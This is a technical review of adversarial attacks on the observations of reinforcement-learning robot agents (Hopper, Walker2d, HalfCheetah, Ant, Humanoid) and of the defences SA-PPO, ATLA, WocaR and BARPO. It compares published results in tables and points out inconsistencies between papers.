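Policies between the first two rows show exactly how much smoothness lowers clean return. Suppose the agent takes the right action with probability ½ + d in every state. Its clean return is 50 + 100d and its return under attack is 50 − 100d, so increasing d raises clean return and lowers return under attack by the same amount. The action distributions at S1 and S2 differ by a total variation distance of 2d, so the attack lowers return by 200d, which is 100 times that distance. The general theorem's upper bound on this loss is 19,802 times the distance.

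The example is unusual in two ways. The adversary can make any state look like any other, whereas a budget of 0.075 on a robot's sensors permits only small errors. The policies also have no memory. An agent that knew its starting state and remembered its own moves could work out where it was and earn 100 under any attack.

### Heavier penalties on Hopper

A robot has to react to its observations to stay upright, and a heavy enough penalty prevents that. Take a motor whose command is a weighted sum of the observed coordinates, with weights kᵢ. The largest change an adversary can cause is ε times the sum of the |kᵢ|, so with σ the standard deviation of the command, the SA-PPO penalty at each state is

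½ ( ε Σ|kᵢ| / σ )².

If the robot must respond to its tilt with a weight of at least 2 to balance, then with ε = 0.075 and σ = 0.4, the penalty is at least 0.07 whenever the robot stays upright. Doubling the budget ε quadruples that minimum. The reward for walking outweighs the penalty when the penalty coefficient κ is small, but when κ is large, training may produce a stiff robot that barely walks.

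The Hopper agents in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* are consistent with this explanation. The κ = 1 agent's clean return of 1,436 is also an upper bound on its return under the strongest attack, since an adversary can always leave the observations unchanged.

The researchers ran the sweep to test whether more smoothness could match ATLA, their method of training against a learned attacker. SA-PPO's lowest return under attack stayed below the ATLA agent's at every κ. They concluded that the policy itself has some weakness that smoothing the network cannot remove.

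The other Hopper results don't show that training against an attacker is better than smoothness, because the clear improvement over SA-PPO came from an ATLA agent that combined a learned attacker, a memory and a smoothness penalty. Its worst attack return was 1,772, compared with 1,076 for the reported SA-PPO agent. An ATLA agent with an LSTM memory but no penalty got 1,224, which is only about 1.3 standard errors above SA-PPO over 50 episodes. The ATLA agent without a memory got 976, less than SA-PPO, contrary to the study's text.

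### If perturbations never change the best action

Li and colleagues argue in two papers, from 2024 and 2025, that robustness and clean return are compatible in most practical tasks. The first paper introduced a method called CAR. Their argument uses a modified model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), in which the adversary may replace the state s only with observations from a set B*(s), none of which changes the best action.

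The ordinary optimal policy takes the best action for whatever state it observes. Every admissible ŝ has the same best action as s, so the attacked agent acts as it would have without the attack and earns the same return. No other policy can do better under attack, because a policy combined with an adversary is itself a policy in the ordinary MDP, where the optimal policy has the highest value. An optimal robust policy therefore exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy.

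On this view, vanilla agents are fragile because training only approximates the optimal policy. Li and colleagues also argue that robustness requires a small maximum error over all states, not just a small average error, since an adversary can look for the few states where the network is wrong.

The assumption cannot hold for the full box of perturbations around every state unless the task is trivial. If any two states within ε of each other had the same best action, one could cross the whole state space in steps smaller than ε and the best action would never change. The ISA-MDP avoids this by excluding from B*(s) any perturbation that changes the best action. The attacks in experiments use the full box, including the perturbations that the theory excludes.

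How much this matters depends on the task. The assumption is plausible in an Atari game, where moving the ball by one pixel changes some pixel values by far more than 1/255. The box around a frame will therefore rarely contain another genuine frame, and an agent that recognized the frame correctly could act as usual.

A robot's observation is a list of positions and speeds, and a slightly altered list usually describes another state the robot could be in. The best motor command varies continuously with the state, so almost every perturbation changes it a little. These small changes may not matter much, because where the action value is smooth around its peak, the loss in value grows with the square of the error in the action. This reasoning fails where a slightly different push determines whether a foot catches the ground.

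The assumption fails in a gridworld from the study that introduced ATLA, where the best move often differs between neighboring cells. The agent has to reach a target without stepping on traps, and the adversary can shift its observed position by one cell. The agent's policy is exactly optimal without the attack, yet the adversary makes it hit a trap again and again. Neural network error can't explain this failure because the policy doesn't use a network. A controller with eight memory states gets almost the full reward under the same attack.

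### Training that settles on poor policies

If an ideal policy could be both robust and good, something else must explain the losses that robust training causes. In their paper of December 2025, Li and colleagues blame the optimization. They compare ordinary training, which maximizes V(s), with max–min training, which maximizes the return under the strongest adversary:

max over policies of [ min over adversaries of Ṽ(s) ].

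In an ISA-MDP, ordinary and max–min training have the same best solution, but neither is guaranteed to find it. Gradient training stops at a stationary policy, one that no small change improves. In max–min training, the average squared gradient provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K updates, down to a floor set by how far the training adversary falls short of the strongest one. The proof assumes smooth gradients and a strongly convex inner problem, which real networks may not satisfy. Even where it applies, it doesn't show how good the stationary policy is.

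An adversary lowers the return of every policy, slightly for robust policies and sharply for fragile ones. If the route from a mediocre robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, return under attack drops along the way, and gradient ascent on that return stays at the mediocre policy.

Li and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in which about a third of the starting policies end up trapped at a stationary policy of low value. They also construct a case in which removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into disconnected parts. These examples prove that such traps exist, but not that they are common in tasks with large networks.

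The evidence from larger tasks comes from a comparison on four simulated robots. Each cell gives the clean return, then the worst return under six attacks, two of which are learned.

| Robot | Vanilla PPO | Max–min training | Loss of clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 32% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 72% |
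| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 68% |

The losses alone could also come from an unavoidable conflict between the two goals, but the returns under attack suggest an optimization problem. Max–min training directly optimizes return under attack, so it should do best on that measure if it finds its optimum. The SA-PPO agents in the same study had higher worst-attack returns than the max–min agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, so max–min training did not find the best robust policies available.

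Max–min training may also lower return by making clean observations unfamiliar, since the agent trains on perturbed ones. On Hopper, the max–min agent scored 2,101 on clean observations but 3,156 under an attack guided by a value function, a difference of more than nine standard errors. An agent that was merely stuck at a poor policy would have no obvious reason to score higher under attack. The pattern doesn't appear on HalfCheetah, where the loss is largest, so unfamiliar observations can't explain that loss.

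### A milder adversary

Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, trains the agent under a weaker adversary. It is a bilevel method, with one optimization problem nested inside another, each with its own objective. In the inner problem, the adversary chooses the observation ŝ in the box that maximizes the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions at s and ŝ. In the outer problem, training adjusts the policy to maximize return when the agent acts on those observations. If the adversary instead minimizes the agent's return, BARPO becomes max–min training. If no perturbation is allowed, it becomes ordinary training.

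SA-PPO solves the same inner problem, but its agent acts on clean observations and is penalized for the divergence itself. In BARPO, the agent takes the changed action, so a change that does not lower return is not penalized.

The KL objective is supported by a proof that when an attacker finds a perturbation by gradient steps on the agent's value, the resulting loss is at least proportional to the KL divergence the perturbation causes, provided that the divergence is small. This lower bound complements the 2020 theorem, which gives an upper bound on the loss. It makes KL a reasonable stand-in for damage, but the perturbation that maximizes KL may not be one that a value-based attacker would find.

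The full method, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary training objective. Li and colleagues tested each adversary with and without that objective. The table again gives clean return and worst attack return. The rounded figures come from the percentage changes reported in the paper.

| Robot | Max–min alone | Max–min plus ordinary objective | KL adversary alone | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,700 / 1,130 | 3,680 / 1,040 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
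| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,270 / 3,470 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,090 | 3,610 / 3,330 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,640 / 2,650 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Switching to a milder adversary, with nothing else changed, roughly doubled clean return and raised the worst return under attack on all four robots, though the worst return rose only 4 percent on Hopper. Adding the ordinary objective to max–min training raised clean return even more on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it barely improved HalfCheetah's return under attack and lowered Ant's. Training against the strongest adversary therefore need not lower clean return, and the milder adversary mainly helps preserve return under attack.

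Some conflict between clean return and robustness remains. Adding the ordinary objective to the KL adversary raised clean return by about a third on HalfCheetah and a tenth on Walker2d, but lowered the worst attack return on both robots. Under its worst attack, BAR-PPO keeps between 36 percent (Hopper) and 66 percent (HalfCheetah) of its clean return. If the alignment theory applied at these budgets, some policy would keep all of its clean return. These experiments don't show whether training still fails to find such a policy or no such policy exists.

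This account makes SA-PPO's small losses in ordinary return in most comparisons less surprising, because its penalty never trains the agent to earn high return under the strongest adversary. The account does not explain the 49 percent loss on HalfCheetah in 2021, which was more likely caused by too heavy a penalty.

### Penalizing the states that matter

Because SA-PPO's penalty ignores how much the action matters in each state, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed a weight for each state:

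w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

WocaR multiplies the smoothness penalty at state s by a weight w(s), the gap between the highest and lowest action values in that state. If the action values run from 90 to 95 in one state and from 10 to 95 in another, the weights are 5 and 85, so the penalty is weighted 17 times as heavily in the second state. In Pong, the states with the highest weights have the ball close to the agent's paddle. In the paper's example of a low-weight state, no action changes the future reward much. When actions are continuous, WocaR searches for the highest and lowest values with 50 steps of gradient descent.

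In principle, this weighting should preserve clean return, because the agent stays free to react sharply where mistakes do little harm. But the weight is crude for robots because it compares the best and worst of all actions, including extreme ones that no perturbation within the budget could trigger. If full force on one motor would topple the robot from almost any position, almost every state gets a high weight.

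Liang and colleagues tested the weight by removing it from WocaR on HalfCheetah and by adding it to SA-PPO, and found that it improved robustness in both cases. They did not present it as a way to recover clean return, and later results give little reason to think it is one. In Li and colleagues' tests, WocaR had a higher clean return than SA-PPO only on Hopper. That comparison does not isolate the weight, because WocaR also trains a second value network to estimate the worst return under attack and steers the policy towards actions for which that estimate is high.

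That second part addresses a problem that no smoothness penalty can solve. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both give the same clean return, and a penalty can make the agent equally steady on either, but a tiny deviation is fatal on the route near the bomb. Taking the other route makes the agent robust without lowering its clean return. To prefer that route, the agent needs some estimate of what an attack could do later.

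### Why return rose on Humanoid

Several mechanisms could explain SA-PPO's gain of 21 to 26 percent in clean return on Humanoid.

The penalty may lead the policy to ignore irrelevant inputs. For the weighted-sum motor above, it is proportional to the square of Σ|kᵢ|, the sum of absolute weights. The lasso, a regression method, penalizes the same sum and sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. If a policy gives each of Humanoid's 376 coordinates a weight of 0.01, the sum is 3.76, and the penalty favors dropping the coordinates that don't help it walk. With so many coordinates and limited experience, vanilla training may produce many accidental dependencies. Li and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues as showing that smoothness can raise both clean return and robustness.

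The benefit does not consistently grow with the number of coordinates, though it should if that were the full explanation. SA-PPO gained in every comparison on Hopper, which has 11 coordinates. On Ant, which has 111, it lost a quarter of its clean return in 2021 and gained nothing in 2025.

Some of the Humanoid gain probably comes from fewer falls. The vanilla agent averaged 5,271 on clean observations, with a standard deviation of 1,074, but 5,648 with a standard deviation of 87 when Zhang and colleagues added random noise. A few of the 50 clean episodes probably ended early, since noise is unlikely to have made the agent walk better. If the vanilla agent earns about 5,650 when it doesn't fall, avoiding falls accounts for roughly 28 percent of the gain to 6,624, and the regularized agent must also have earned more in its normal episodes.

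The rest may reflect easier optimization. A penalty changes the objective that training optimizes, and a mild constraint can keep an agent away from the kind of poor policy where a strong adversary can trap it. SA-PPO is less sensitive to the learning rate on this robot, which fits that explanation.

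## Gradient attacks on SA-PPO and what they miss

The first evidence that SA-PPO agents resist attacks came from gradient attacks, which compute each perturbation from gradients at the current step and do not plan ahead. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used three of these attacks, a hybrid of two of them, and random noise. The critic attack is meant to make the agent take a low-value action, the maximal action difference attack is meant to change the action as much as possible, and Robust Sarsa is a critic attack with a better critic.

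### The critic attack

A critic is a network that estimates values. The critic attack, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the observation ŝ in the box B(s) that minimizes

Q(s, π(ŝ)),

where π(ŝ) is the action the agent takes when it observes ŝ. The true state s stays in the first slot because a false reading doesn't move the robot. The attack starts at s and takes a fixed number of steps against the gradient, which by the chain rule is

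Jᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = π(ŝ),

with J the matrix of derivatives of the policy. The attacker therefore needs two networks, the policy for J and an action-value critic for ∇ₐQ. The 2018 version took the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) instead, which adds a term for how good the false state would be if it were real. Zhang and colleagues removed that term and found the attack more successful.

If the critic is inaccurate, the gradient can point in a useless direction. DDPG trains an action-value critic, so the attack can run on DDPG agents as designed, and it cut a vanilla Ant agent's return from 1,487 to 187. But it left a vanilla pole-balancing agent at a perfect 1,000, while Robust Sarsa reduced the same agent to 92. The pole-balancing agent was therefore fragile, but attacking it through its own critic didn't reveal this.

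PPO learns only the state value V, not an action-value function, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to search for the ŝ that minimizes V(ŝ). This is a poor substitute because an observation with a low value doesn't necessarily lead the agent to a harmful action. Suppose a robot is upright and the lowest-value observation in the box shows it leaning slightly forward. V(ŝ) is low because leaning robots tend to fall, but the agent responds by correcting for the lean, and a small correction may do an upright robot no harm. On Humanoid, the vanilla agent scored 5,495 under this attack and 5,271 without it.

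### Maximal action difference

The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs no critic. It maximizes

( μ(s) − μ(ŝ) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(s) − μ(ŝ) )

over the box, where μ is the policy's mean action and Σ its covariance. The attacker needs the policy network but no rewards and no access to the simulator. The attack searches with SGLD, for the same reason as SA-PPO training does.

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quantity that SA-PPO training minimizes. MAD therefore repeats training's inner search at test time, on the states the agent visits. For agents trained with SGLD, the search method is also the same, so the attack may miss the same perturbations that SGLD missed in training. MAD is a reasonable check on whether the penalty worked, but, like the penalty, it doesn't account for an action's consequences.

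Suppose one perturbation shifts a humanoid robot's arm command by 0.3 and another shifts its ankle command by 0.1, with equal variances. The squared changes are 0.09 and 0.01, so MAD selects the arm perturbation, even if the robot relies on its ankle to stay upright.

### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a new critic for the attack. Zhang and colleagues freeze the agent, let it run, and record each state s, action a and reward r, together with the next state s′ and next action a′. They then fit an action-value network by minimizing the sum, over the recorded steps, of

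[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]².

The first term is the loss of Sarsa, a standard method for learning the action values of a fixed policy. The second term penalizes sharp changes in the critic's output between near actions, where "near" means, for example, within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, as in SA-PPO training.

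A critic can estimate values accurately and still have misleading slopes. Suppose the true value of an action a is 100 + 10a, and the network has learned 100 + 10a + 0.5 sin(100a). The sine term adds a ripple of at most 0.5, or about half a percent, which hardly affects the Sarsa loss. But the learned slope is 10 + 50 cos(100a), which has the wrong sign for about 44 percent of actions, so an attacker who follows it will often push the agent towards better actions. Within a distance of 0.05, the ripple can change the estimate by 1, while the true slope changes it by only 0.5, so the second term of the loss mostly flattens the ripple.

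The attacker then runs the critic attack as before, using the new critic. The attacker needs the policy network and enough interaction with the environment to learn action values, but does not need the critic from the agent's own training. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ against each agent and kept the critic that reduced return the most.

The smoothing term made the attack much stronger on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper, the SGLD-trained SA-PPO agent scored 3,643 when attacked using a Sarsa critic without the term, which was more than its clean return, and 1,403 when the critic included it. The term did not consistently strengthen the attack on Humanoid, where the vanilla agent scored 716 under the unsmoothed critic and 1,036 under the smoothed one.

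The hybrid attack, RS+MAD, minimizes a weighted difference between the RS critic's value and the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues again tried several weights and reported the lowest return.

### The attack results of 2020

The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes at the budgets used in training. The "adversarial" agents are PPO agents trained under the V-based critic attack for half or all of their steps.

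| Robot and agent | Clean | Critic | Random | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, vanilla | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper, adversarial 50% | 174 | 69 | 141 | 42 | 49 | 44 |
| Hopper, adversarial 100% | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO SGLD | 3,523 | 3,666 | 3,080 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO convex | 3,704 | 3,698 | 3,709 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
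| Walker2d, vanilla | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d, adversarial 50% | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −12 | −11 |
| Walker2d, adversarial 100% | −113 | −112 | −111 | −112 | −114 | −115 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO SGLD | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,895 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO convex | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,475 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, vanilla | 5,271 | 5,495 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
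| Humanoid, adversarial 50% | 234 | 198 | 240 | 148 | 98 | 102 |
| Humanoid, adversarial 100% | 141 | 140 | 142 | 140 | 113 | 113 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO SGLD | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,614 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO convex | 6,401 | 6,398 | 6,208 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

How robust SA-PPO looks depends on the gradient attack. On Hopper, the convex agent keeps 93 percent of its clean return under MAD but 33 percent under RS. The attack also changes which solver looks better. The convex agent beats the SGLD agent by 446 points under MAD but loses to it by 167 under RS, and both gaps exceed three standard errors.

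On Walker2d, MAD is nearly useless as a test. The SA-PPO agents and the vanilla agent all keep 97 percent of their clean return under it, yet the vanilla agent keeps only 20 percent under RS.

Even under the strongest attack in the table, SA-PPO does much better than vanilla PPO. The SGLD agent's lowest return is 1.9 times the vanilla agent's on Hopper, 2.7 times on Walker2d and 6.9 times on Humanoid. The advantage holds across agents. Zhang and colleagues attacked at least 15 of each kind, and the SA-PPO agents had a higher median and higher quartiles under the strongest attack. SA-PPO also did better at every attack budget they tried.

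Adversarial training would look better if agents were compared by the fraction of return they retain, meaning the lowest return under attack divided by the clean return. The Humanoid agent trained under attack at every step retains 80 percent, compared with 73 percent for the convex SA-PPO agent. But the adversarially trained agent's clean return is only 141, which leaves little to lose under attack, and adversarial training failed here because the agents never learned to walk.

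Later studies only partly confirm these figures. For the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports a clean return that matches the 2020 convex agent's to within rounding, but a return under RS of 3,808, compared with 2,168 in 2020. A weaker version of RS could explain that difference, but not the one under random noise, where the return is 4,867, compared with 4,475 in 2020, a gap of about 44 standard errors. The same agent under the same noise should not differ that much, so the 2021 attack results may come from a different agent than the clean return.

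The 2025 results, by contrast, match the 2020 results too closely. Li and colleagues report an SA-PPO agent on Hopper that scores 3,662 ± 6 under the critic attack and 1,407 ± 36 under RS. The 2020 SGLD agent scored 3,666 ± 8 and 1,403 ± 55. The Walker2d figures are similar too, and separately trained agents rarely agree this well. Li and colleagues describe training 17 agents of their own, but for these two robots they may have tested the trained agents that Zhang and colleagues released. If so, these results repeat the old measurement and do not show that a new training run gives the same robustness.

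### A trap that a short-sighted attack misses

RS uses action values that include future rewards, but its critic learns them from episodes in which nobody attacks the agent. RS therefore scores each action as if the attack stopped right afterwards, and it can miss an action that is harmless by itself but lets later attacks do serious damage.

Suppose a robot walks along a path for 10 steps and earns 10 per step, so its clean return is 100. While it is on the path, the attacker can make it do one of two other things:

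- Stumble: it earns 5 for that step and stays on the path.
- Sidestep: it earns 9 and ends up at the edge of a drop.

Without an attack, the robot at the edge earns 10 and steps back onto the path. An attack can make it step off, which earns 0 and ends the episode. The table compares the three possible first actions.

| First action | Reward now | Return if the attack then stops | Lowest return if the attack continues |
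|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 10 | 100 | 19 |
| Stumble | 5 | 95 | 14 |
| Sidestep | 9 | 99 | 9 |

An RS attacker with a perfect critic uses the third column. It picks the stumble, which has the lowest value there (95), and makes the same choice at every later step, so the robot finishes with a return of 50. An attacker who plans uses the last column. It makes the robot sidestep and then pushes it off the edge, which leaves a return of 9. A test with only the RS attack would therefore suggest that the robot keeps half its return under attack, when it keeps only 9 percent against the planning attacker.

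At the edge, the RS attacker would make the agent step off, since stepping off has a value of 0. But the agent never reaches the edge, because the attacker's value estimates leave out its future attacks and so show little benefit from a first move in that direction. More gradient steps or a more accurate critic of the same kind would not help. The attacker would have to re-estimate the values with its own future attacks included, using data from the edge as well as the path. Repeating that process is reinforcement learning, which is how two learned attackers work: SA-RL, which outputs the perturbation itself, and PA-AD, which chooses a direction in which to push the agent's action and then finds the perturbation by gradients.

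MAD doesn't plan either, and might find the trap or miss it depending on which action differs most from walking. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PA-AD, calls step-by-step attacks "myopic", sorts the existing ones into four types, and proves that in some situations they may miss the strongest adversary. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and planning may add little if one bad push is enough to topple a robot.

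### The untested Humanoid result

SA-PPO's best result under attack is on Humanoid, where the SGLD agent kept 92 percent of its clean return. The attacks were strong enough to cut the vanilla agent's return to 884 or less, but RS may have been poorly suited to the regularized agents. Its smoothing term raised the vanilla agent's return and made no clear difference for the SGLD agent, which scored 6,115 without it and 6,201 with it. An accurate critic is presumably harder to learn for Humanoid than for Hopper, because Humanoid has many more observed coordinates.

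Li and colleagues tested on Humanoid again in December 2025, using a version of the robot with 348 observed coordinates instead of 376. They again reported the median agent for each method, and for SA-PPO they chose κ from 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Agent | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 5,227 | 5,320 | 4,232 | 1,059 | 910 |
| SA-PPO | 6,315 | 6,313 | 6,385 | 6,321 | 5,889 |
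| BAR-PPO | 6,615 | 6,612 | 6,698 | 6,623 | 6,031 |

The SA-PPO agent kept 93 percent of its return under the RS attack, almost the same share as in 2020. Its clean return and its small variation between episodes differ from those of both 2020 agents, so this looks like a real replication. BAR-PPO's lead under RS is only about 1.2 standard errors.

Neither study used a learned attacker on Humanoid. The 2021 study that introduced SA-RL did not test that robot. Li and colleagues ran SA-RL and PA-AD on their other four robots, and only against the median agent of each method, because these attacks take a lot of computation. A limited literature search found no later test of a learned attacker against an SA-PPO Humanoid agent. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attack policy against controllers for humanoid robots, but the policy perturbs motor commands as well as observations, so the results would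 not transfer directly.

Li and colleagues used both kinds of attack on four robots. SA-PPO's score was lower under the stronger learned attacker than under RS, by 9 percent on Hopper, 64 percent on Walker2d, 47 percent on HalfCheetah and 46 percent on Ant. Similar reductions would lower the Humanoid agent's score from 5,889 to between about 2,100 and 5,400. This range is only a rough guide, because Humanoid may be sturdier than the other robots, and a learned attacker that has to choose 348 numbers at every step may fail to find the agent's weaknesses.

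## Attackers trained to output the perturbation: SA-RL

A Robust Sarsa (RS) attacker evaluates each action as if the attack stopped one step later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* removes this limitation with SA-RL, an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to learn how much damage its future perturbations can do.

### The attacker's decision process

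By the lemma of 2020, the attacker of a fixed policy π faces an ordinary MDP, with the observation ŝ as its action and the agent's reward, sign reversed, as its own. The agent becomes part of the attacker's surroundings, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a).

To keep the attacker inside the box B(s), Zhang and colleagues give it a large negative reward C whenever it leaves. If the agent's rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, any C below −199 is enough. An attacker that leaves can earn at most 99 afterwards, so its total is below −100, the lowest total possible for an attacker that stays in the box.

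Under the strongest attacker, the agent's value Ṽ satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ],

where the second sum runs over the next states s′. An RS attacker with a perfect critic minimizes the same expression with V(s′), the value without an attack, in place of Ṽ(s′). In the earlier example of the robot near a drop, V gives the sidestep a value of 99 and Ṽ gives it 9.

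In a small task with known rules, a computer can solve this equation exactly by starting from any guess for Ṽ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A simulated robot has infinitely many states and admissible observations, so the attacker has to learn from experience instead.

### Training the attacker

SA-RL represents the attacker as a neural network and trains it with PPO. At each step:

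1. The network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program adds Δ to s and clips every coordinate to within ε of its true value, which gives ŝ.
3. The frozen agent receives ŝ and chooses an action.
4. The simulator applies the action to the true state and returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, and the loop repeats.

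The attacker doesn't use the agent's weights or gradients, which RS and the maximal action difference attack (MAD) both need. But it needs the true state, the rewards and a great many attacked episodes, which are easy to get in a simulator but much harder to get from a robot that someone else controls.

The researchers call this attack "optimal", in quotation marks. The exact solution of the attacker's MDP is the strongest attack possible within the budget, but a trained network only approximates it. PPO may converge to a mediocre attack, or never sample the sequence of perturbations that would topple the robot. The return under SA-RL is therefore an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case return.

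The study's results show signs of this. An optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as RS, yet RS left a lower return than the trained attacker did in 5 of the 28 combinations of robot and training method. Each gap is one to three standard errors, so some may be due to chance. Four of the agents in those five cases also had an LSTM memory, which the theory doesn't cover because it assumes that the agent reacts only to its current observation. The attackers trained against those four also had an LSTM.

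To reduce the chance of relying on a weak attacker, they trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent, with different learning rates and exploration bonuses, and reported the lowest return. For RS they tried only 30 critics, so SA-RL had more attempts as well as a better objective. They ran SA-RL only on the median agent of each kind, which they had selected using other attacks.

### SA-PPO under SA-RL

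*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports the means and standard deviations in the table, which are taken over 50 episodes. SA-RL was the strongest of six attacks against each of these eight agents.

| Robot and agent | Clean | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, vanilla | 3,167 ± 542 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 ± 2 | 1,130 ± 42 | 1,076 ± 791 |
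| Walker2d, vanilla | 4,472 ± 635 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 ± 61 | 3,808 ± 138 | 2,908 ± 1,136 |
| Ant, vanilla | 5,687 ± 758 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 ± 384 | 3,412 ± 1,755 | 2,511 ± 1,117 |
| HalfCheetah, vanilla | 7,117 ± 98 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 219 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 ± 20 | 3,283 ± 20 | 3,028 ± 23 |

Replacing the RS attack with SA-RL lowered SA-PPO's return by about a quarter on Walker2d and Ant, by 8 percent on HalfCheetah and by 5 percent on Hopper. The Hopper difference is half a standard error, so SA-RL was not clearly stronger there.

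The large spread on Hopper suggests that SA-RL sometimes failed. If the attack had no effect in 4 of the 50 episodes and the robot scored about 850 in the rest, the mean and spread would be close to those in the table. In that case, an attacker that succeeded every time would have reduced the return to about 850 instead of 1,076.

The vanilla agents lost much more. Their returns fell by 80 percent on Hopper and 76 percent on Walker2d, and became negative on Ant and HalfCheetah. RS had made those two robots stop, but SA-RL made them travel backwards, which takes a long series of coordinated pushes. SA-PPO's losses were 71 percent on Hopper, 35 percent on Walker2d, 41 percent on Ant and 17 percent on HalfCheetah. The penalty therefore protected the other three robots against these attackers, but on Hopper it raised the lowest return by only 440 points.

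On HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO agent kept 83 percent of its clean return under attack, but that clean return was half the vanilla agent's.

Results in the same study hint that SA-PPO's gradients can mislead an attacker. In the Snooping attack, the attacker records the agent for 100 episodes, trains a network to imitate it, and computes MAD perturbations on the imitation. This should be weaker than running MAD on the agent itself, and against the vanilla Ant agent it was, with a reward of 3,668 under Snooping and 1,759 under MAD. But against the SA-PPO Ant agent, Snooping was stronger, with a reward of 4,079 compared with 4,662 under MAD, a gap of more than four standard errors.

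### Conflicting results for Walker2d

SA-RL should do at least as much damage as a gradient attack on the same agent. In 2021, it left SA-PPO with a return of 2,908 on Walker2d. But in 2020, Zhang and colleagues had reported 2,076 under RS combined with MAD, for an agent with the same clean return. The 2021 tests did not include that combination, but its absence can't explain the difference, because RS alone also left a much lower return in 2020.

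| SA-PPO agent | Clean | Random noise | MAD | RS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2020 | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,709 ± 24 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Hopper, 2021 | 3,705 ± 2 | 2,710 ± 801 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 2020 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,475 ± 49 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
| Walker2d, 2021 | 4,487 ± 61 | 4,867 ± 39 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |

The budgets and training lengths match, and the 2021 appendix gives the same 30 RS settings as in 2020. The results under random noise also conflict. The 2021 agent did better than the 2020 agent on Walker2d but about 1,000 points worse on Hopper. A change in the strength of the noise could explain one of these shifts but is unlikely to explain both.

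The 2021 attack results may therefore come from different agents than the clean returns, but neither paper says so, and the appendices do not settle this. The 2021 list of settings gives κ as 0.03 for Hopper and 0.003 for Ant but leaves it blank for Walker2d. The learning rates for Hopper and Walker2d are also swapped between the two papers, probably by mistake in one of them.

The discrepancy is unexplained, and it affects how far the figure of 2,908 can be trusted. If both papers tested the same agent, then 100 to 200 learned attackers missed a weakness that a gradient attack had already found, and the agent keeps at most 46 percent of its clean return, not 65. If they tested different agents, then two SA-PPO agents on the same robot differed by 1,640 points under RS, and a result for one agent is a poor guide to another.

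### Training the agent and attacker in turn

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent against such an attacker. PPO first updates the agent on a batch of experience collected under the current attacker. The agent is then frozen while the attacker collects a batch and PPO updates the attacker.

The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's because several true states may produce the same observation. With a fixed attacker, the agent therefore faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations help it infer the true state, so the researchers also gave some agents an LSTM.

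The table shows the worst attack return of each kind of agent. The last column adds a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's.

| Robot | SA-PPO | LSTM only | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
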